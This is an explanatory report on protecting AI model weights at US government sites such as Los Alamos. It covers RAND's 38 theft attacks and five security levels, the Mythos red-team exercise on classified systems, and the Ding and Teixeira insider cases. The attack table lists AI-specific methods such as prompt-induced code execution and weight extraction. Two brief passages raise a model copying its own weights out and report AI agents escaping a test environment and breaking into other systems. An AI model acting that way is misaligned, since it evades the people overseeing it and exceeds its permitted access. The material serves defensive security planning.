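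Each update requires another delivery of weights to the laboratory, so OpenAI can't fix a fault overnight, as it can for its ordinary customers. A known fault may remain for weeks or months. But the laboratory can test a new version before scientists depend on it, and doesn't have to worry that the model will change in the middle of an experiment.

The two arrangements differ most in how the developer can withdraw its models. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for all its customers. OpenAI has no equivalent way to disable its model at Los Alamos. It could ask the laboratory to delete the weights, but it would need a witness with a security clearance to confirm the deletion, or would have to take the laboratory's word. It probably couldn't get the drives back, because storage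 that has been inside a classified system normally stays there until it is destroyed.

The government would have good reason to refuse a remote off switch even if one were possible, because a weapons laboratory shouldn't depend on a tool that its supplier can turn off during a dispute. Such disputes do happen; Anthropic, for example, has objected to some of the ways the military might use its AI. But a developer that can never withdraw a model will want to be more careful about which one it hands over. A contract could address both concerns fairly well by setting an end date and letting OpenAI's cleared staff watch the weights being deleted.

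These terms will matter more when Los Alamos gets its next machines. The move to the classified network cut off some scientific projects on Venado, which according to Vox is one big reason for building two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less classified science. Vox expected them in the summer of 2026, but in July NNSA (2026) still described them as planned, with Hewlett Packard Enterprise building them and Nvidia supplying the chips. If a developer puts the same weights on both, a thief can choose the less protected machine, which would make the weights less secure without making the weapons data less secure.

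### Did an AI model break into classified systems?

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The remark seemed to undermine the idea of relying on classified networks.

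A US official gave the Associated Press a milder version on 23 June, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) also stresses that this was a red-team exercise, not an outside breach.

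Finding a flaw is a separate step from using it to break in. The official's version is more precise than Warner's and probably closer to what happened. But the official was anonymous, had some reason to play the matter down, and denied only that finding flaws within hours implied exploiting them within hours, leaving open whether Mythos exploited any. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. Warner was repeating something he had heard, in a brief remark at a hearing on other matters, so his "almost all" is weak evidence.

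Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Mythos, unlike earlier models, can also write code to exploit the flaws it finds. Much of that account comes from Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic benefits if its model seems powerful. The NSA has no such interest, and it too has reportedly been impressed by how quickly Mythos finds vulnerabilities. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* adds that officials did not disclose which bugs Mythos had found or whether the agency already knew about them.

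In a letter asking the administration to lift its order against Anthropic, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were arguing about access to the models, not about Warner's remark, and many of them use AI models in their own security work. Their point is a fair reason not to single out one company, but it offers little reassurance to anyone guarding a classified network, because if other models are nearly as good, more attackers can obtain one.

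For Venado, the exercise suggests that the systems behind the air gap have many weaknesses, and that someone who gets inside, or smuggles in a capable model, could find them much faster than before. A laboratory that relied on the gap and neglected its other defenses would be vulnerable to a single infected drive. The exercise doesn't show that the gap itself fails. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Mythos crossed from the internet into a disconnected network, and the testers presumably gave it access that an outsider would lack.

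The laboratory may also install the capable model itself. In April Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a model similar to Mythos for a small set of companies. If such a model eventually replaces o3 on Venado, every scientist with an account will have a tool that might be able to find flaws in the machine it runs on. The laboratory could restrict which programs and files the model can reach, but this would make it less useful.

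Fixing flaws quickly would help, but repairs take longer on disconnected networks because someone has to bring in each one and test it. Repairs also carry risks. In November 2026 the NSA's internal classified network suffered outages for at least two days, and the agency told staff to stagger their arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the system. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that the Director of National Intelligence blamed maintenance affecting PHP, a common programming language. A source said that national security work continued.

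## RAND's list of attacks and its five security levels

People who work on AI security often rate how well a site protects its weights on a scale of one to five. The scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Anthropic (2023) had recently released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the strength of its safeguards to the dangers of its models, and OpenAI had a similar framework. Such policies often named the attackers that a dangerous model should be safe from, but did not specify what a company had to do to stop them. RAND tried to supply this detail with a list of 38 ways to steal weights, five grades of attacker and five levels of defense.

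The study covers only the theft of weights, not tampering, sabotage or the theft of chips. A laboratory could therefore reach a high security level and still be running a model that someone had altered before it arrived.

### The 38 attacks

RAND (2024) drew on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs. Six were government national security staff, six came from the security industry, four had previously worked at frontier AI companies, and two specialised in insider threats.

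RAND listed an attack if its researchers found evidence that someone had carried it out successfully. They also included a few attacks that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts confirmed from non-public cases.

| Category | Attacks on the list | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Known flaws that the victim has not patched; reported flaws without a full fix; single zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about); a ready supply of zero-days | Hackers began their breach of LastPass, a password manager, through media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix came out |
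| Stealing logins (4) | Deceiving staff; cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; turning limited access into wider access | A caller poses as an engineer with a lost phone and persuades the help desk to reset a password |
| Breaking the access system (4) | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; bugs in its code; theft of the secrets it depends on | A spy agency gets a supplier to weaken the encryption in a login product |
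| Going around the access system (3) | Wrong settings; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways in | Someone leaves an old checkpoint on a test server that nobody monitors |
| Attacks specific to AI (5) | Existing flaws in machine-learning software; flaws planted in it; prompts that make a system run code; working out the weights from a model's answers; training an imitation on the answers | A rival questions a model in bulk and trains its own on the replies |
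| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Crossing an air gap; side channels, such as signals that leak from equipment; wiretaps | An antenna near the building picks up radio emissions from the machines |
| Physical access (7) | Reaching the machines; planting portable devices; reaching devices kept elsewhere; evading entry controls; defeating the protection built into hardware; armed break-in; military takeover | A visitor leaves behind a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of a computer |
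| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment the organisation uses; outside code in its software; suppliers that hold its information | A cooling contractor's maintenance login leads into the data centre's network |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes; extortion; getting a spy hired; pressure on the organisation; access that the organisation itself approves | A foreign service pays off an engineer's debts in return for a copy |

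RAND stresses that strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. A nuclear site's guards, for example, help mainly against the seven physical attacks.

The study also mentions one or arguably two cases in which a leading model had leaked permanently, involving Meta and the French company Mistral. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, which may be why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* did not count these leaks as thefts.

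### Five grades of attacker

RAND calls its grades operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5, and defines each by roughly the most that an operation could draw on:

| Grade | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Existing advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One capable hacker | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
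| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or the insider's own access |
| OC4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state | 100, including spies and people who can break into buildings | One year | $10 million | Legal cover, access to communications networks |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

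The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. OC3 combines two different attackers, a well-funded gang and an employee with little money but authorized access. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The same intelligence service can appear at OC4 or OC5, depending on how much it wants the target. The top states can run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, which at the full budget would cost:

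100 operations × $10 million = $1 billion.

That is as much as one OC5 operation costs, although an OC5 operation spreads the money over several years. Even a superpower will therefore make only a handful of top-priority attempts. A data centre's operator has to judge whether its weights are valuable enough to attract one.

### Matching attackers to attacks

The experts estimated how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each attack, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point covers the next 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. RAND showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The final scores roughly reflect the middle of the experts' opinions, but the researchers disregarded any view that contradicted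 known cases.

The row for "digital access to air-gapped networks" is the most relevant to Los Alamos:

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of success | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

RAND counted an attack as successful if it achieved a step that directly helps the attacker reach or remove the weights, so the chance of getting the whole file out is lower than the estimate. RAND also considered whether the attacker would be willing to try, so an attack that is possible but too risky gets a low score. It assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security plus the defense the attack has to overcome, in this case the air gap. A weapons laboratory has much more than basic security, so the chances there are presumably lower at every grade.

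On the other hand, each score is for a single operation. If an ordinary state operation has a 30% chance, the middle of its band, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.66, or about two in three.

Real attempts on one site are not independent, because a failed attack may alert the defenders or the attackers may learn from it. But an operator who reads a score of 2 as "unlikely" could underestimate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

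RAND also used the scores to help assign defenses to security levels. As a starting point, it put each defense in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for the relevant attack. Air-gap attacks first score above 1 at OC3, so measures against them start at SL3. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so SL3 is also where a company has to start worrying seriously about its own staff. Only states score above 1 for nine of the attacks (the study's text counts eight), including getting a spy hired, armed break-ins and reading signals that leak from equipment. A company preparing only for criminals can ignore these nine, but resisting states requires dealing with nearly all of them.

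The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and attackers up to OC3, but disagreed much more about states and about physical, supply-chain and human attacks. The scores for states could well be too low, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What each level adds

Each security level, or SL, corresponds to the attacker with the same number, and includes every measure from the levels below it.

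SL1 should stop amateurs. It consists mostly of things any competent company does, such as updating software, keeping access logs and requiring proof of identity beyond a password. The company can rely on a commercial cloud provider for physical security.

SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. The company keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, and tracks the copies. It holds its encryption keys in a dedicated system, uses guarded data centers with visitor logs, and hires outsiders to test its defenses. Most of these measures are ordinary, but applying them everywhere is difficult. SL2 does not cover insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

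SL3 addresses threats from insiders and crime syndicates. Fewer people are allowed to work with the weights, and only through a software interface that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions can require approval from more than one person. Staff sweep the building for unauthorised devices, and an elite outside team with inside knowledge of the system's design tests the system by attacking it. The company also has to secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

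SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading states. At the most critical points, RAND no longer trusts software and wants hardware to enforce the rules, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Confidential computing protects the weights while the chips are using them. Nobody may bring a phone near the machines. The company vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and employs people who can find zero-days and have experience dealing with intelligence agencies. These measures considerably reduce productivity and convenience.

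SL5 is meant to defend against top-priority operations by the most capable states. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of these operations, a more cautious definition than at the lower levels, where a system "can likely thwart" its attacker. The weights stay on a completely isolated network except when they are serving users. Everyone who enters is supervised. Hardware and software come from inside the organisation or from an extremely reliable supplier, and each of the model's calculations takes the same time so that timing reveals nothing. If the system breaks down, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if customers have to wait.

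SL3 has two independent layers of security, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an even chance of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through all of them would be 1 in 4 at SL3, 1 in 16 at SL4 and 1 in 256 at SL5. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker could get past them by bribing that person.

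RAND meant the levels to apply also to models that another organisation runs on its own premises, as Los Alamos does. Venado has some features of SL5, including an isolated network and government rules for classified information. These don't establish that it is an SL5 site, because public accounts don't show whether it has SL4 measures such as confidential computing, and lacking one would weigh against an SL5 rating. DOE's terms for Oak Ridge did not specify a level, so a tenant might have met them at any of several levels.

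### Why SL5 was out of reach

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", mainly because companies serve paying customers over the internet. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect a connected system from a determined and capable state. Keeping stored weights offline helps, but a model with online customers needs some way to receive questions and send back answers.

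The study recommended a new device for this, modelled on the hardware security modules that banks use to store cryptographic keys. It would keep the weights inside a sealed unit and allow only a narrow set of inputs and outputs. Engineers still had to develop such a device for AI, and confidential computing was not ready for production in mid-2024. Other measures required companies to rethink how they build data centres, which can take years.

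RAND also thought that companies would probably need help from the national security community. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further, arguing that the US government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, proposes a national programme to make SL5 available in case the country needs it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about data centres that only run finished models. It concludes that proven technology is already good enough for these sites if their owners accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access.

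### From benchmark to standard

In 2024 RAND described its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A security team could adapt them to its own circumstances. DOE would need a more precise standard to write a security level into a lease, because an inspector would have to be able to decide whether a site meets it.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. It too recommends developing one, in phases that go from current best practice up to protection against sophisticated states. Governments could then use the standard in their purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to show insurers and customers how secure they were.

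On 22 July 2026 Jair Aguirre of RAND presented a "RAND SL3 Standard" at an online workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes much of the government's technical security guidance. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes the workshop as part of the agency's work on standards for secure AI data centres. NIST's agenda gives only the title of Aguirre's talk, which followed one on a detailed standard for SL5. SL3 is a sensible place to begin because the experts of 2024 disagreed about its details, whereas for SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what would work at all.

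SL3 was already a common reference point. *Safety Security Framework*, a template for developers' safety policies, requires security that meets at least the goal of SL3, and Google DeepMind has tied one of its security grades to roughly the same level. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), researchers at RAND extended the scale to research secrets.

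### Where developers stand now

The public estimates of developers' security levels come from outsiders and unnamed sources. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group working towards SL5, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

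The most recent and most specific estimate comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), published in the Financial Times on 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter said that both companies were at or just below SL3.

These estimates agree fairly well, but none comes with a published assessment. It is also unclear how the reviewers would grade a company that has some SL4 measures but lacks some from SL3. The Mythos incident in April gives the estimates some support, because outsiders reached that model through a contractor's environment, and at SL3 a company's suppliers should be about as secure as the company itself.

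If the leading developers are near SL3, a government site has limited ability to keep their weights secret. Stealing a less secure copy is one of the 38 attacks RAND lists, and RAND gave both grades of state operation the top score for it. A foreign service that wanted o3 in 2025 would probably have tried OpenAI's commercial servers before Los Alamos. The laboratory's stronger protection still helps secure its weapons data and makes its copy of the weights harder to tamper with.

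### Objections to the levels

The levels rest heavily on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the attackers that matter most to a nuclear site. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others called unnecessary or impractical. RAND reports these disagreements and argues that there is no good alternative to judgement, because an estimate based only on detected attacks would leave out most of what states do. This is a fair argument for using the levels as a rough guide, but a weaker one for having confidence in any single score.

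The scores are also becoming outdated. In 2024 the experts gave an amateur at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day. A year later, as Thiergart notes, someone used o3 to find one in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Mythos can reportedly exploit such flaws as well as find them. Grading attackers by staff and budget will therefore tend to underrate small ones that have a capable model. RAND warned that feasibility could change substantially, and an updated table would answer much of this objection.

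Thiergart also wants developers to treat AI models as a new type of insider, because a model might try to copy its own weights out of a data centre. RAND's list of 38 attacks does not include this. An isolated network and a limit on outgoing data would restrict a model as well as a spy, but background checks and integrity tests for employees would not help against a model.

Another objection is that formal levels encourage people to confuse following a policy with being secure. A company can complete every item on a list and still have an obvious hole that the list missed. RAND acknowledges this danger but argues that looser frameworks are more dangerous because they let each company decide for itself what "secure" means, even when the public would share the damage. The study defines each level by the attacker it should stop and treats the list only as a guide to getting there. It also includes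 realistic tests, and at SL4 the company's testers have to try to steal the weights. RAND's answer will be harder to defend under a formal SL3 standard, because an inspector can check for a locked door much more easily than for the ability to resist a criminal gang.

The most sceptical critics doubt that any file in regular use can be safe from a state determined to steal it. They may be right, and even SL5 is not defined as a guarantee against such theft. But security that eventually fails can still be worth paying for. Thiergart expects better defenses to at least make attacks much more expensive, so a state could afford to attack fewer sites. Delaying a theft also helps, because weights lose value as better models come out.

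## Insider theft and the Google chip-secrets case

The best-documented insider theft from an AI company happened at Google. Over almost a year, software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the supercomputers it builds from them. Model weights do not appear in the charges, but whoever operates a data centre at Savannah River will need to keep technical knowledge like that in the files on site to run thousands of chips as one machine. A jury convicted Ding on 14 counts in January 2026, and the judge has since overturned half of them.

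### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, including software that helps GPUs work efficiently. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the stolen secrets into seven categories. Three cover the internal parts of Google's TPU chips, the machines built around the chips and the software that manages them. Two cover the machines and software that Google developed for GPUs, which it buys from another company. The other two cover a network card that moves data quickly between computers.

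The original charges, in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), were narrower but identified the chips as versions 4 and 6 of the TPU. Google did not announce its sixth-generation TPU until May 2024, so version 6 was probably still in development when Ding copied the files.

Prosecutors told the court that Ding had transferred 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which may cover only the documents containing trade secrets.

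The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reported that Google described Ding as a junior employee. Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing. Google had reason to play down his importance, and Ding had reason to exaggerate it. If Google was right, a junior employee could access the designs of its most advanced chips.

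### How Google missed it

Google had guards, cameras and badge readers at its buildings. It logged what employees did on its network and automatically limited the access of anyone travelling to China. The dates below come from the superseding indictment.

| Date | What Ding did | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Pasted text from internal documents into a notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account | Logged the uploads but did not notice them |
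| June 2022 | Received an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, for about $14,800 a month | None, because he did not disclose it |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf | None mentioned |
| By 30 May 2023 | Founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai | None, because he did not disclose it |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Learned of the pitch five weeks later |
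| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files, from China, to a second personal account | Detected the upload and questioned him |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | Had a colleague scan his badge so that he seemed to be at the office | Filmed the colleague, but did not check the footage until 29 December |
| 8 December 2023 | Signed a statement that he had deleted all of Google's information | Left his network access in place |
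| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | Cut off his access three days later, after learning of the pitch |

Google then searched the records of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one.

Google used data loss prevention software, which watches for confidential material leaving a network. The Justice Department, quoted in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, said Ding evaded it by copying the text into new files. Google's security team was also supposed to receive an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. The fake badge scans should have triggered this alert if Ding was using the network from China on those days, but the indictment does not mention an alert.

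The statement Ding signed on 8 December did not protect Google either. According to the Justice Department, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he must have done it after signing the statement. He had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home on 6 January.

### The verdict and the sentence

The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each offense for every category of trade secret. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it.

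Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, because the law protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), they said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, and Google labelled confidential documents inconsistently. They also said that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the secrets. The jury rejected these arguments in about three hours. But a company can meet this legal test and still fall far short of SL3, the level at which RAND expects protection against insiders.

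On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage charges and left the theft convictions in place. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and said the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads that ended in April 2023, and the judge doubted that plans from months later could show what Ding intended during the uploads. The prosecutors replied that the uploads and the December download were parts of one continuing scheme. The former CIA officer's statement to senators that a Google engineer stole AI secrets for China therefore goes further than what the court has accepted.

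Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme that funded it and three linked companies. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. Ding is appealing his conviction.

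Outcomes in other recent cases have varied widely. Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a Southern California company, transferred more than 3,600 files and pleaded guilty in July 2025 to stealing trade secrets about technology for detecting nuclear missile launches and helping fighter planes evade missiles. He received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the US Department of Justice. A man in Arizona who admitted conspiring to steal semiconductor designs was sentenced only to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. In July 2026, the Justice Department dropped economic espionage charges against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

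Prosecution alone seems unlikely to deter someone in Ding's position. The restitution he owes is close to one year of the salary Rongshu offered him, although a prison term and a criminal record will be a much heavier penalty. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A more careful theft might never be detected, given that this one went unnoticed at Google for 19 months.

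### Which safeguards would have helped?

Under a rule of least access, employees can open only what their jobs require. Ding worked mainly on GPUs, yet three of the seven categories concern the TPU. A stricter rule might have kept some of those files from him, though his work on the wider software platform probably gave him a reason to see others. It would not have protected the GPU documents he needed every day. In a leased data centre, a technician who replaces failed drives has no need to read the weights on them, and encryption can prevent the technician from doing so.

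Requiring approval from two people works best for rare actions, such as copying a weights file. It would have been impractical for Google to require a second signature whenever an engineer opened a design document, but it could have required one before anyone sent files to a personal account, or blocked personal accounts on work laptops. Either step might have stopped Ding at the first upload in May 2022. Two-person approval also works only if the second person is willing to refuse. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge was one of his former interns and presumably found it awkward to say no.

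Logging and review offered the best chance of catching Ding. Google had records of his uploads from the start but apparently did not go through them until 29 December 2023. It had good reason to do so three weeks earlier, when it caught him uploading files from China. Searching his upload history then would have taken little effort, and Google would have found more than 1,000 earlier files before he downloaded them to his own computer. The search would not have undone the uploads, so companies also need to review large transfers by employees they do not yet suspect.

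Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both carry it out and hide it. For example, someone who administers a machine should not be able to erase its logs. Google seems to have done this well, because the records of Ding's uploads survived. A company can also divide knowledge. Ding's files covered the chips, the machines, the software and the network, so together they described much of the system. If Google had split access to these files among separate groups of employees, he could have taken only some of them.

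Vetting in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because the offer from Beijing came three years later. Repeated checks could have found more, including two undeclared jobs and a five-month stay in China. His talk to investors was the most visible sign, and learning of it finally led Google to search the logs.

Ding sent the files over the network, so inspection at exits would not have stopped him. Such inspection matters much more at Los Alamos, where a thief would probably have to carry a drive out of the building. A guard comparing faces with badges would have exposed the false scans in December 2023, but most of the copying had ended long before then. Google collected his laptop on 4 January, the day before he was due to leave, but the files were already elsewhere.

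AI agents with privileged access can act as insiders too. OpenAI has disclosed that in July 2026 AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into other systems. Operators can limit an agent's access, require a person to approve its riskier actions and review its logs, much as they would for an employee.

### A leak by someone with a clearance

Many of the people around Venado have been through far stricter vetting than Google's staff. Before the government grants a security clearance, investigators look into the applicant's finances, criminal record, drug use and foreign contacts, and interview people who know the applicant. The government can keep checking afterwards and withdraw the clearance.

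Jack Teixeira passed this process and held a Top Secret clearance while maintaining computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. From 2022 he shared classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat service Discord. He typed some of it out and later posted photographs of printed documents. His superiors saw him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022 and told him the next month to stop looking into it, but he kept his access. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents had spread across the internet, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

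The background check for a clearance is good at finding existing problems, such as heavy debts or undisclosed ties to a foreign official. The clearance process also makes the holder's legal duties clear. But investigators can't reliably predict what somebody will do later, and they are least likely to detect a motive that leaves no trace in the records. Teixeira, for example, was not working for a foreign government and seems mainly to have wanted to impress his friends.

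As in Ding's case, he could read far more than he needed, and his organization did not properly follow up on warning signs. Clearances at Los Alamos therefore do not remove the need to restrict who can open the weights or to review what administrators do with them. On leased land, where DOE might not require clearances at all, those controls would have to be the main protection against insider theft.

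### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Employees can also take valuable knowledge in their heads, without copying files as Ding did. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's earlier work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

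A stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains later, whereas stolen weights provide a single finished model. Using the method still requires chips, data and skilled engineers. One such method is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made chatbots much more useful. A rival that had learned of it before publication could have improved every model it trained afterwards.

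The study lists 44 ways to steal insights, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Six are new: former employees, coaxing information out of people in conversation, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and corrupting training data so that a model later leaks secrets. Some of the most important ideas in AI can be explained in a short conversation, and the 20 experts who took part worried most about human spying and careless talk.

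The difference in size is enormous. If a page of text takes about 3 kilobytes, the text of all Ding's documents comes to:

14,000 pages × 3 kilobytes = 42,000 kilobytes, or 42 megabytes.

The 2-terabyte weights file described earlier is nearly 50,000 times larger than Ding's documents. A cap on outgoing data that would delay a theft of weights for years could let his documents through in about an hour. A company can also keep weights on a few servers, but its insights are spread across laptops, messages, slides and employees' memories. It can't encrypt what employees remember or recover it when they leave.

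RAND's answer is mainly to divide knowledge into compartments, so that few people know everything about an important method. The study sets out five insight security levels, or ISLs, which match the same five grades of attacker as the levels for weights and add to them:

| Level | Examples of added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on the network | Minimal |
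| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; formal procedures when staff leave | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, labels on documents, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Two people present for access to the most sensitive insights, soundproof rooms, travel limits, reporting of relationships | Changes how the organization operates |
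| ISL5 | Isolated and shielded buildings, cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site | Severe |

Google already had some of these measures, including data loss prevention, which belongs to ISL3. Ding's case suggests that the quality of such measures matters as much as having them. The study's scores combine experts' yes-or-no judgements about each method into a five-point scale, so a high score means that many experts thought a method feasible, not that it is likely to succeed.

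These levels matter less at Los Alamos than at a leased site. OpenAI could deliver o3 without explaining how it was trained, although the weights reveal something about the training methods. A company that trains models on DOE land would have many more secrets about its methods there, in its code and in what its engineers know.

### What the safeguards cost employees

Protecting insights means restricting the people who know them. Experts on both sides agreed that the strictest measures improved security and reduced productivity, but some doubted that the added security was worth the lost productivity. People with a background in ordinary cybersecurity also questioned expensive physical measures that most former intelligence staff thought essential.

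Hiring would also suffer. Normally only American citizens can get a security clearance, so a company that required one for all its research would exclude many AI researchers who work in the United States. Others would refuse to tell an employer about their relationships or ask permission to travel. A site might reasonably accept these losses for the few people who can copy the weights, but would find it much harder to run a whole research team this way.

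Monitoring also catches innocent people. Suppose that a company has 2,000 employees, two of them thieves, and that its software flags 90% of thieves but only 1% of honest staff:

- 2 thieves × 0.9 = 1.8 thieves flagged
- 1,998 honest employees × 0.01 ≈ 20 honest employees flagged

About eleven of every twelve people flagged would be innocent, so an alert is a poor reason to accuse or suspend someone, though it does justify looking at their file transfers. To produce these alerts, the software also has to record a great deal about everyone's working day.

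The burden may fall unfairly on employees with ties to China. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. Law360 also reports that he later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. In an earlier case in Tennessee, the same state as Oak Ridge, prosecutors accused Anming Hu, a university researcher, of hiding Chinese ties from NASA. A judge acquitted him in 2021, finding "no evidence that defendant had a scheme to defraud Nasa" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*).

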